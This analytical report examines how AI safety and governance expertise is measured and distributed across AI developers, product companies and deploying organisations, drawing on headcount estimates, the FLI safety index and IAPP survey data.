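# AI safety expertise in large and small organisations

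## What counts as safety expertise, and how it is counted

AI safety expertise is the skill to test AI systems for harm, govern their use, handle their failures or research how to make them safe. People with this expertise work for companies that train AI models, for firms that sell products running on those models, and for the hospitals, banks and public offices that use the products. Rismani and Moon (2022), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, noted that often only large technology companies can afford specialists, while small and medium-sized ones make do with free guidance or hire consultants when they need them.

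How evenly safety expertise looks spread across organisations depends on who is counted. A company may employ ten lawyers who write rules for AI but nobody who can test a model, while a start-up with no "safety" job titles may test its product every week. Dedicated safety staff do this work as their main job, while others do it in addition to their work as, for example, a privacy officer or an engineer.

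### Four jobs

The US Department of Defense (DoD) lists the tasks involved in testing an AI system before release in *AI Test & Evaluation Specialist*, a profile in its catalogue of work roles. The specialist draws up a test plan, chooses the metrics and their confidence levels, attacks the system under conditions close to real operation, checks how users interact with it and reports what failed. Attacking the system in this way is called red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The job takes programming, statistics, and judgement about how rigorous a test the system needs and whether a good result on the test data will carry over to other data. It produces a test plan, stored test data, a report and sometimes an assurance case, which is a structured argument from the evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025)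 points out that the field has no agreed scope or assessment criteria for red-teaming. The term alone therefore doesn't show how much work a firm did, which could be a month of attacks or an afternoon.

Somebody also has to set and enforce the rules for a system's use, a function companies call responsible AI or AI governance. DoD's *AI Risk & Ethics Specialist* assesses the technical and social risks of a system from its purchase or design onwards, draws up a plan with milestones for reducing them, makes sure everyone knows who is responsible for which risk, and helps find ways for users to report concerns. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP and the software company Credo AI, describes governance professionals who understand AI, have experience in risk and compliance, and can turn legislation into policies that staff can act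 on. Their work produces written policies, risk assessments and mitigation plans.

Detecting and handling incidents follows testing. An AI incident is an event in which a system causes harm or comes close to causing it. The person responsible notices the event, limits or switches off the system, finds the cause, tells the people affected and the supplier, and makes sure that something changes. This takes investigative skill, including the ability to reconstruct a failure from logs and judge how serious it is. DoD assigns parts of the job to its risk role, such as reassessing risk whenever a system changes in a major way or users report unintended consequences. The work is recorded in an incident log and an after-action report. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies and found that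 they increasingly document the failures users report and build internal databases of them.

Model safety researchers study why models misbehave and how to prevent it, and their work is less tied to any single product. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, includes in this field interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make the model fail) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). The work requires machine-learning skill and the ability to design experiments, and it produces papers, code and sometimes tests that other people use.

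Real positions combine parts of these four jobs. Rismani and Moon identified seven occupations from 79 job postings and 14 interviews: two kinds of researcher, the data scientist, the engineer, the manager, the director and the policy analyst. The engineer in their list builds tools to monitor a system for bias, which is partly testing and partly incident detection. Large companies can split such tasks among several people, whereas small ones, according to the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, look for one person who covers everything.

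### From developer to deployer

A single AI product usually passes through several organisations, and each could do some of this work. The developer trains the model, a product company builds an application on it, and the deployer uses the application in its own work or with its own customers. All three may be one company, but often they are separate companies that have had no contact with each other.

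Legal texts use other words for the same chain. Under the EU's AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system and places it on the market under its own name, and a "deployer" uses the system under its own authority. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts organisations by these definitions. A company that integrates a model into a system is a "downstream provider" under the Act, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Academic usage is looser. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that "downstream developer" has no generally accepted definition. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the "deployer" is the firm that adapts a model for a particular use, which this report calls a product company.

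Knowledge is also divided along the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that users know best what they will do with a system but may not know of limitations that others found further up the chain, and that nobody has complete information. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses Cobbe and colleagues' term "accountability horizon" to describe how little of the chain a firm can see beyond its own contract partners. This was less of a problem with older, single-purpose systems. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains that the developer and deployer often created such a system together, so both could foresee the harms.

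The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each organisation the tasks for which it has, or could get, the necessary information and ability. Developers should identify foreseeable uses and misuses. Product companies and deployers should use the information developers give them, ask for more where they need it, and report problems back up the supply chain. This division is sensible, but it assumes that each organisation employs somebody who knows what to ask.

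### An invented case: a clinic group buys a chatbot

In an invented example, a group of four clinics with 60 staff buys a chatbot that books appointments. The seller is a product company with 25 employees, and the chatbot runs on a large developer's model. The clinic group's practice manager chose the product. The other staff are doctors, nurses and receptionists, and there is no IT department.

| Job | Developer | Product company | Clinic group |
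|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Tests the model for general harms | Tests whether bookings land in the right slot | The manager tries a dozen messages |
| Rules for use | Publishes terms of use | Ships default settings | Nobody |
| Incidents | Has a team for its own model | Has a support mailbox | Nobody |
| Research | Has a research team | Nobody | Nobody |

One evening a patient asks a clinic's chatbot for an appointment because her chest has hurt since noon. The chatbot offers her one on Thursday. A receptionist sees the booking the next morning, phones the patient and sends her to hospital. The receptionist mentions it to a colleague, but nobody writes it down or tells the company that supplies the chatbot, and its other customers keep using it with the same settings.

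It is hard to say that the developer or the product company neglected an obvious duty. The developer had never seen a clinic's messages, and the product company had tested bookings. The clinic group was best placed to know that patients mention symptoms when they ask for an appointment. A local evaluation, a test of the bought system on the deployer's own data and users, would probably have shown the problem, and a rule that any message about symptoms goes to a person would have contained it. Nobody was responsible for either task or for handling the incident. The missing research matters much less, because a clinic can rely on outsiders for research more than for knowledge of its patients.

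The gap can widen without anyone intending it. If the manager later has the chatbot sort patients by urgency, the clinic group has changed the system's purpose. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* explains that a deployer that does this can become a provider under EU law. If that happened, the group would take on a provider's duties with the same 60 people.

### Three ways of counting

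How much safety expertise the 25-person product company appears to have depends on what is counted. One of its software engineers spends half of each week trying to make the chatbot misbehave, and the company has published one report of her tests. Counting job titles gives 0 safety staff. Counting full-time equivalents, where 1 stands for one person's whole working time, gives 0.5. Counting visible outputs gives 1, although here the 1 is a document rather than a person.

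Job titles are the easiest sign of expertise to count, since job adverts and professional profiles are public, but they lag behind the work people do. Rismani and Moon searched three job sites every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, and found so few relevant adverts that they added others from mailing lists and referrals. The US government's list of 923 occupations did not include machine-learning engineer or AI ethics manager at the time. New titles have appeared since, but *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (2026), an analysis of 1,143 US adverts for privacy jobs, suggests that employers often add AI governance to existing privacy roles, which a search for AI titles would miss.

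One can instead classify people by what they do. DoD defines its cyber workforce by "the work an individual is performing, not their position titles", and its *Cyber Workforce Framework* now describes 74 work roles. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, similarly requires developers to notify employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). But classifying people this way takes a lot of work. *Actions Needed to Improve DOD's Workforce Management* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the department had written its AI work roles but had made nobody responsible for entering them in its personnel data. It therefore could not fully identify its AI workforce,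 even though it was counting AI staff in general, within one employer, and had access to its own records.

Outsiders have much less information to go on when they estimate full-time equivalents. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates roughly 1,100 for the whole field from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and its author calls the final step for each organisation "an intuitive guess". Readers found one organisation listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The author also agreed that the figure for 2015, about 50, was too high, because the model assigned each organisation its present staff from the year it was founded. The estimate leaves out people who only sometimes do safety work and covers only organisations that belong to the safety field, so it would miss the half-time engineer in the invented product company. It is a reasonable guide to the order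 of magnitude of specialist research and policy work, but a poor guide to expertise in ordinary firms.

Anyone can check visible outputs, but these outputs leave out private work, including much red-teaming. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relies on 22 interviews partly because companies often do this work in confidential settings that researchers cannot observe. Legal requirements also distort the count. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to adopt written governance frameworks and report safety incidents, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A small firm that does equally careful work need not publish anything. Comparisons based on documents therefore tend to overstate the difference between large and small organisations.

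### Measures of size

"Large" and "small" also need careful definition, because the usual measures are headcount and revenue, and an organisation can be small by one and not by the other. In the survey behind the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, which had more than 670 respondents, 8% worked for organisations with fewer than 100 employees, but 20% worked for organisations with annual revenue below $100 million.

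Laws on advanced AI set thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 applies above 10^26 operations, whereas the EU's AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models from 10^25, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations therefore meets only the EU threshold. Training compute is a property of the model and a poor guide to the organisation. The 60-person clinic group and a bank with 80,000 employees both have zero training compute if they only buy AI, while a laboratory with 150 people may have more than any bank.

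Ownership complicates all of these. The text of SB 53 reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. A laboratory with 40 staff and hardly any sales therefore counts as large if a conglomerate with enough revenue owns it and its model passes the compute threshold. Ownership can also affect access to expertise. If a hospital chain owned the invented clinic group, the practice manager might be able to borrow the chain's testers, but a table sorted by headcount would still list her employer at 60.

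### Titles and competence

None of these figures measures how well people do the work. In a review by Deng and colleagues, more than 120 of the 161 studies found that even staff with responsible-AI tasks often lacked the expertise or training to do them. In one of these studies, from 2023, practitioners ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair. A count by job title or hours would include these practitioners in full. Most of the studies were interviews, with 27 participants on average, so they show that the problem is common in the settings researchers have studied, but not what share of staff it affects.

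A search of job titles can also miss people who do safety work, such as customer service staff who test AI tools. The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS says in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* that any employee can join its "Purple Team", which attacks the company's AI tools before release and looks for fixes.

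## Safety staff at AI developers

AI developers do not publish how many people they employ to make their models safe. Parmy Olson, a technology columnist at Bloomberg, asked four of the best-known developers for the figure in early 2026, and none supplied it. Outsiders have had to estimate it, and their estimates differ several-fold, mostly because they counted different groups of people.

### Olson's count

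Olson asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to count the people doing safety-related work at OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Elon Musk's xAI (which makes Grok). The firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public pages. Safety-related work included keeping AI tools in line with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from damaging users' mental health. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a reprint of Olson's column in the Indian newspaper Mint, reports 373 people working full time on safety among an estimated workforce of more than 11,000, or at most 3.4%. In the original column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), Olson concluded that spending on such roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money that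 goes into more powerful systems.

The number could be too high or too low. Glass.ai deliberately searched widely, considering people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws. Some of these people may not be employees, yet Olson compares them with a total made up of employees. But a search of public pages also misses anyone who has no profile or describes the job in other words. Olson calls the result a rough approximation.

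OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, and again declined to give their own. Glass.ai had found 119 safety staff at Anthropic. The company replied that this "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI, because safety work is part of all its key teams. Google DeepMind also said that people across the company contribute to safety. xAI did not answer.

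The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI developers about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it sent them a questionnaire that asked them to list their technical safety teams and the approximate number of full-time equivalents in each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but left out the numbers. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which has the smallest of these teams, was the only one of the four to give a size. It reported a Safety Center with more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate product safety such as classifiers and the prevention of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules).

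### The field count and its critics

The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the forum post that estimated the whole field at roughly 1,100 full-time equivalents, gives much lower figures for the same companies. About 600 of the 1,100 do technical work and 500 work on policy, governance and advocacy. The post's list of technical organisations, compiled with an AI search tool, has 70 entries, of which 68 were still active in 2025, with 620 full-time equivalents. Anthropic has 40 of these, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, while xAI is not on the list.

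A reader found the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind surprisingly small. The author replied that they covered only teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and were estimated from the companies' research agendas and publications. The author conceded that the figures might be too low because both companies had grown quickly, and that many other employees who sometimes do safety work could add a good deal to the effective total.

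The reply explains the gap but does not close it. An engineer who builds the filter that stops a chatbot from giving weapons advice does safety work by any ordinary standard, but the author's method does not count her because she publishes no research and belongs to no research team. Glass.ai would probably have counted her if her profile mentioned the filter.

The developers' share of the field also depends on the definition used. In the forum author's list, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI together have 85 of the 620 technical staff, or 14%, and most of the field works in universities, nonprofits and public institutes. Replacing those 85 with Glass.ai's 373 and leaving the rest unchanged raises the developers' share to 41%. That figure is too high because it mixes a narrow definition with a wide one, but the gap shows that neither figure is strong evidence of where safety specialists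 work.

### Different denominators

Calculating safety staff as a share of a company's workforce also requires a figure for total staff. In February 2026, Olson put Anthropic's workforce at roughly 2,000 in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). She put OpenAI's at double that in *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, and her column on safety staff puts Google DeepMind's at about 4,000. These figures allow a rough comparison.

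| People counted | Number | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers, full-time safety researchers (forum post) | 85 | about 10,000 employees | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, full-time safety researchers (forum post) | 40 | about 2,000 employees | 2% |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, all safety-related work (Glass.ai) | 254 | about 9,000 employees | 2.8% |
| Four developers, all safety-related work (Glass.ai) | 373 | more than 11,000 employees | at most 3.4% |
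| Anthropic, all safety-related work (Glass.ai) | 119 | about 2,000 employees | 6% |

The two rows based on the forum post are somewhat too low, because the post dates from 2025 and the workforce figures from 2026. Even so, Anthropic's share is three times as large under one definition as under the other, and it is higher than the other developers' shares under both.

Safety staff as a share of all employees is also hard to compare between companies. Google's own sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind's 4,000 employees include few salespeople, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own. If Anthropic moved its sales staff into a separate company, its safety share would rise even though nobody's work had changed. Growth can lower the share. OpenAI plans to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One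 Flight* (2026), a post on a website with no named author. If OpenAI grows to that size from about 4,000 and keeps the same number of safety staff, its safety share will halve. The absolute number of safety staff probably matters more for some jobs, such as testing a new model before release, because hiring more account managers does not create more testing work. For other jobs, such as reviewing what customers do with the product, the work grows with sales.

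### Publications and job adverts

Since the companies keep their staff numbers private, some analysts have looked at what they publish. In January 2026 one of them collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publication index. The analyst used an AI model to estimate from each title whether the work was about safety, making models more capable or something else, and fitted a curve for each company. The safety share of publications had risen at OpenAI, risen slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly fallen at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety. The three companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did.

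Readers soon found reasons to treat these shares with caution. The analyst had collected posts from Anthropic's main research page but missed the separate blog where its alignment researchers publish much of their work, which lowers Anthropic's share. The analyst agreed that a new version should include the blog. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science that has nothing to do with chatbots, which lowers its share too. The companies also keep most of their work on improving language models secret while publishing safety work fairly freely, which raises every share. A post can represent a year's work by a large team or a week's work by one person. Anthropic's decline may only mean that its product teams have started to write more. The measure can show what a company chooses to talk about, but finding out how its researchers spend their time would require the company's private records.

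Job adverts are harder to use as publicity, because companies normally post them to fill vacancies. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) analysed the leading laboratories' open positions in early March 2026 for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. Part of this growth was in adverts for engineers who help customers adopt the products, which rose from 5% to 11% of the total at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. OpenAI had 21 adverts for its chip project, which Denain and Hutcheson put at 3% of its total, so it must have had roughly 700 open roles, about 50 of them in research.

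Denain and Hutcheson have no separate category for safety, and their research share is not a ceiling on safety staff because some safety jobs are outside research. Digital Watch's *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists* reports that Anthropic looked for a policy specialist to design and monitor the rules for how its models respond to questions about chemical weapons and explosives. An analyst could easily classify that job as policy. An analyst could also mistake communications jobs for safety jobs. Marketing Brew reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a smaller developer, have advertised posts for people who shape the public story of responsible AI, including a senior manager for "policy narratives" at Cohere. A search for the word "safety" might well find these posts and miss the explosives specialist.

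A more basic limit, as Denain and Hutcheson point out, is that adverts show the jobs a company wants to fill, not the people it already has. One advert can lead to ten hires or none. A company with a complete safety team would advertise no safety jobs, and neither would a company that had never thought of having one. The sales figures show where the two companies expect to grow, and if they hire in those proportions, safety staff will become a smaller part of the workforce even as their number rises. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of OpenAI's and Anthropic's adverts, which somebody could use to add the missing safety category and follow it over time.

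### Teams dissolved, moved and enlarged

The most public changes have happened at OpenAI. In 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team, led by its co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI promised to use 20% of its computing power for safety research. Within a year it had dissolved the team, and both leaders had left. A headcount would understate the loss, because researchers with a large share of the company's computers can run experiments they otherwise could not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025*, published in July 2025, still advised OpenAI to "rebuild lost safety team capacity".

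OpenAI closed another team in February 2026. Intelligibberish reports that it disbanded Mission Alignment, a team of seven, and gave the members other work, though I would not put much weight on an anonymous post for the details. OpenAI lost up to seven safety staff that month if they are counted by job title, but if they are counted by hours spent on safety work, the loss may be anywhere from none to seven, depending on what the members did next.

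OpenAI has enlarged Preparedness, its team working on catastrophic risks, and has advertised for researchers and a threat modeller, who would work out how somebody might misuse a model. Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that it filled the post of head of preparedness in February 2026. Because the new head came from Anthropic, the appointment did not add a specialist to the industry. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) describes the laboratories in general as trying to bolster their safety teams, with OpenAI looking for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. In its answers to the 2026 questionnaire, OpenAI listed eight safety subteams and projects under two leaders, including interpretability, alignment evaluations and the oversight and control of models. The Future of Life Institute previously advised OpenAI to rebuild its teams, but now asks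 it to remove its leadership's power to overrule the internal safety advisory group.

Anthropic lists teams for alignment science, interpretability, safeguards and red-teaming of its most advanced models. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to a column in Mint. The team may well have stayed the same size, in which case counts of safety staff would not reflect his departure.

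It is unclear whether xAI has a safety team. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful one. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, xAI lost half of its founders within a few months, and an anonymous former employee claimed that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Musk explained some of the departures as a restructuring to work faster. The former employee may have a grievance, and the claim cannot be literally true of xAI's whole history, because the company had published biological, chemical and cyber test results for its model Grok 4.1. The people who ran those tests may have done so alongside another job.

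### Separate teams or safety work in every team

Anthropic's answer to Olson about its low number, that safety work belongs to all its key teams, has some merit. Engineers who build a product know its weak points and can fix faults themselves, while a separate team may see the product only shortly before release, when it can do little except write a report. Specialists in a separate team can also become easy to ignore. The employees with the most influence may not be in a safety team. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes how a small group of elite researchers has challenged executives at OpenAI and other companies. Researchers and other employees at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, though an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology.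 Such researchers have leverage because they are scarce and hard to replace, unlike most people in a compliance department.

This kind of influence has drawbacks as a safety measure because it depends on what a few people care about, and they can leave or lose their jobs. Curi also reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in early October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which she interprets as a sign that the company will tolerate only limited dissent.

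The first argument for separate safety teams is that product engineers and their managers have a reason to test less when a launch is close, while people whose main job is testing have less reason to, or none. Some of the work also takes knowledge that ordinary product teams lack, such as how a virologist would troubleshoot a failed experiment. Outsiders can also ask a separate team how many people it has and what it found. If a company says that everybody works on safety, outsiders cannot tell whether 500 people spend a fifth of their time on it, equivalent to 100 full-time staff, or only attend a training course once a year.

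However, a separate team with no authority may achieve little more than a scattered team. Former staff told Olson that they had rarely seen a company hold back a model over safety concerns. Reviewers recruited by the Future of Life Institute had trouble finding anyone with the power to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment against the executives' wishes. Meta's framework gives its board no power over deployment, and xAI has not defined who decides. The reviewers gave Anthropic credit for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who answers for its safety framework.

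Anthropic's procedure for its model Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that giving one person responsibility for a safety decision works best when that person draws on the knowledge of ordinary teams. The company had to decide whether the model could speed up AI research enough to require stricter safeguards. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, based partly on conversations with employees and on observing how researchers worked with the model. The weakness is that this judgement was qualitative and internal, so outsiders can read only the conclusion.

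None of the headcounts can show whether separate safety teams or spreading the work across a company produces safer models. The counts are biased towards separate teams, because specialists are easier to find in a named team. Companies that spread the work out can fairly object to this, but they could also publish an estimate of the hours their staff spend on safety.

### Tests that developers publish with a model

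Safety staff can also be assessed by what they produce instead of by their number. Many developers release a new model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities and the tests they ran on it. For the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reviewed the system cards for the main models of nine developers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026, and recorded which dangerous abilities each developer had tested for. A panel of seven experts then graded the developers from A+ to F in six areas, including risk assessment.

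| Developer and model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automating AI research | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Yes | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Yes | Yes | No | D- |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No | One benchmark score | No | F |
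| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No | No | No | F |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No | No | No | F |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No | No | No | F |

The amount of work behind a "yes" can vary widely. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts try to get Claude Opus 4.7 to help them make a biological or chemical weapon. It also gave the model long virology tasks and tested whether it could design DNA sequences that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. The experts found the model good at bringing together published knowledge and weak at anything that required a new approach. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 included three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols written down by experts, and OpenAI compared the model with 12 people who had PhDs. A score of only 36.4% marked the top fifth of these experts, which gives some idea of how hard the questions were.

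xAI mostly used existing question sets on general knowledge, faulty laboratory protocols and scientific papers, and its model card did not assign Grok 4.1 a level of risk. For cyberattacks it used a question set and Cybench, a collection of hacking exercises. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of the 35 Cybench exercises that Anthropic gave it, and Anthropic concluded that exercises of this type had become too easy to show much about the newest models. xAI's result for the older Grok 4.1 can still tell a reader something, but the test will tell less with every new model.

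Z.ai's single score could be mistaken for a safety test result. GLM-5 got 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to judge how dangerous its model was, but Z.ai presented its score as an achievement.

Company size only partly explains the differences in the table. DeepSeek and Mistral are small beside Google or Alibaba, and they published nothing on these three dangers. But Alibaba Cloud, part of one of the world's largest technology groups, published nothing on them either, while Anthropic, with about 2,000 employees, published some of the most detailed tests. The five developers that published tests on at least two of the dangers are also the only five that have published a safety framework, a document setting out which abilities would lead them to add safeguards or delay a release. Having a framework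 is probably a better predictor than size, though this may only reflect a general willingness to publish safety documents. US state laws now also require the largest developers to publish summaries of such tests.

The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China requiring developers to test for the extreme risks in the table. Chinese rules do require security assessments before release, and developers file information about their systems with regulators. A Chinese company can therefore test its model and meet the regulator's requirements without publishing anything. Nine companies in three regions are too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of national law and company habits.

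### What the grades measure

The table above records only what companies disclosed. A "no" for DeepSeek means that it published no such test, though it may have run one. The Future of Life Institute says its index has the same limitation. Because companies control what they disclose, the institute finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume that official reports are true. Four of the nine companies (xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the questionnaire, so the panel had less information about them.

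An F for risk assessment is strong evidence that outsiders have no published test to rely on, which is what a customer choosing a model needs to know. It is weaker evidence of how many testers the company employs. The top grades come closer to measuring testing, because those companies described their methods in enough detail for the panel to criticise them. The panel pointed out that no company had run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task, on the models in the index. Almost no company had an independent body review its tests. OpenAI stated that outside testers had finished only after its own staff were already using the model widely, too late to inform that use.

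Even a detailed report may describe a slightly different model from the one people use. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the last round of safety tests and had not mentioned them in the summary it published with the model. The changes may well have been harmless. The institute learned of them because Google DeepMind answered its questionnaire, but four of the other companies did not answer it.

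The index's grade for information sharing is meant to cover disclosure, but it also gives credit for engaging with laws on AI safety and for supporting a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A company could disagree with that call and still test its models carefully. The grade for current harms comes closest to measuring the models themselves, because it draws partly on outside researchers' benchmarks and on incidents that journalists and courts have brought to light. xAI got an F for current harms, mainly because people had used Grok to produce sexualised images, including of minors.

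The overall score averages all six areas, which hides these differences. Alibaba Cloud, with none of the three tests, scored 0.87 out of a possible 4.3, and xAI, with two of them, scored 0.65. Alibaba Cloud's higher score does not show that it tests its models more thoroughly than xAI.

Changes in scores over time are also easy to misread. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave OpenAI 2.31, a C+. Six months later the company scored 2.28, which the institute's table shows as a C. DeepSeek fell from 1.02 to 0.47 and xAI from 1.17 to 0.65, while Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32. Between the two editions, the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel. These changes probably don't fully explain a fall as large as xAI's, since the company also stopped answering the questionnaire. OpenAI's fall of 0.03 could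 come from one reviewer marking slightly more strictly.

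## AI governance staff in companies that use AI

In companies that use AI built by others, safety work is mainly governance. The most detailed figures on who does this work come from the IAPP, whose annual survey in spring 2024 included 25 questions on AI governance. More than 670 people in 45 countries and territories answered, and 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance.

That figure combines organisations of 50 employees with others of 100,000. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* doesn't give rates by size, but its tables contain enough information to calculate them.

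### The calculation by size

The IAPP published the mix of organisation sizes among respondents who said yes and among those who said no. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees make up 5% of the yes group and 20% of the no group. Out of every 100 respondents, 77 said yes and 23 said no, so these small organisations account for 3.85 of the yes respondents (5% of 77) and 4.6 of the no respondents (20% of 23). The share of small organisations that said yes is therefore 3.85 out of 8.45, or 46%. The same steps give the rates for the other sizes.

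| Employees | Share of the yes group | Share of the no group | Working on AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 5% | 20% | 46% |
| 100 to 999 | 17% | 32% | 64% |
| 1,000 to 4,999 | 28% | 20% | 82% |
| 5,000 to 24,999 | 24% | 21% | 79% |
| 25,000 to 79,999 | 13% | 3% | 94% |
| More than 80,000 | 13% | 3% | 94% |

The IAPP rounded all of these inputs to whole percentages, which matters most in the small groups. The 5% in the first row could be anything from 4.5% to 5.5%. Allowing for this rounding, the rate is between 42% and 49% for the smallest organisations and between 92% and 95% for each of the two largest groups.

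Chance adds more uncertainty than rounding does. Only about 54 respondents worked for an organisation with fewer than 100 employees, so even in a random sample the 46% for that group would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The dip from 82% to 79% in the middle of the table is too small to be meaningful. The gap between the smallest and largest organisations is much too wide to be due to chance, and the tables by revenue show the same pattern, with a rate of about 56% for organisations with annual revenue below $100 million and 96% for those above $60 billion.

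The sample was not random, however, because the IAPP surveys privacy professionals. A small firm that employs one has already made somebody responsible for how it handles data. The hypothetical clinic group with 60 staff and no IT department would have had nobody to answer the survey. The true rate among small firms is therefore probably below 46%.

The headline figure of 77% also depends on the mix of organisation sizes, because 71% of respondents worked for organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and most firms are far smaller. If 90% of organisations had fewer than 100 employees, 9% had between 100 and 999, and 1% had more, the rates in the table would give about 48% overall.

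Some small organisations may have little AI to govern. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees made up 8% of all respondents but 28% of those that did not use AI. Close to 90% of organisations that used AI for a purpose such as data analysis or customer service were working on governance, compared with 30% of those that did not use it. The IAPP published no table that combines size, AI use and governance work, so we cannot tell how much of the gap between small and large organisations would remain among AI users alone. Some of it probably would, since larger companies in the survey also had larger teams and budgets.

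A company could also have truthfully answered yes after doing very little work, such as writing two pages of rules for using chatbots. According to the IAPP, companies often have a written policy but no dedicated employees until they decide that AI is central to their strategy.

### Team sizes and budgets

Most AI governance teams are small. When the IAPP asked how many people organisations would need for AI governance over the next 12 months, 78% of respondents answered between one and ten and 13% between 11 and 20. The average was 9.8, pulled up by a few organisations that wanted dozens.

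Only 10 of 671 respondents said they would need nobody for AI governance, which the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* presents as a sign that few organisations are satisfied with their staffing. Yet only 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional at the time, and 10% among those already working on AI governance. This would make sense if most organisations planned to give the work to existing staff. The IAPP's wording also suggests this, since it refers to the number of people that organisations expect "to task" with AI governance.

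Large teams are rare, and most of them are in very large companies. Organisations with revenue below $100 million made up 20% of respondents, 17% of those with a team of one to ten people and 2% of those with a team of 11 to 20. None had a team of more than 30. The published percentages for teams above that size are all multiples of a third, a fifth or an eighth, which suggests that only about 19 respondents had a team that large. About 14 of the 19 worked for companies with revenue above $20 billion.

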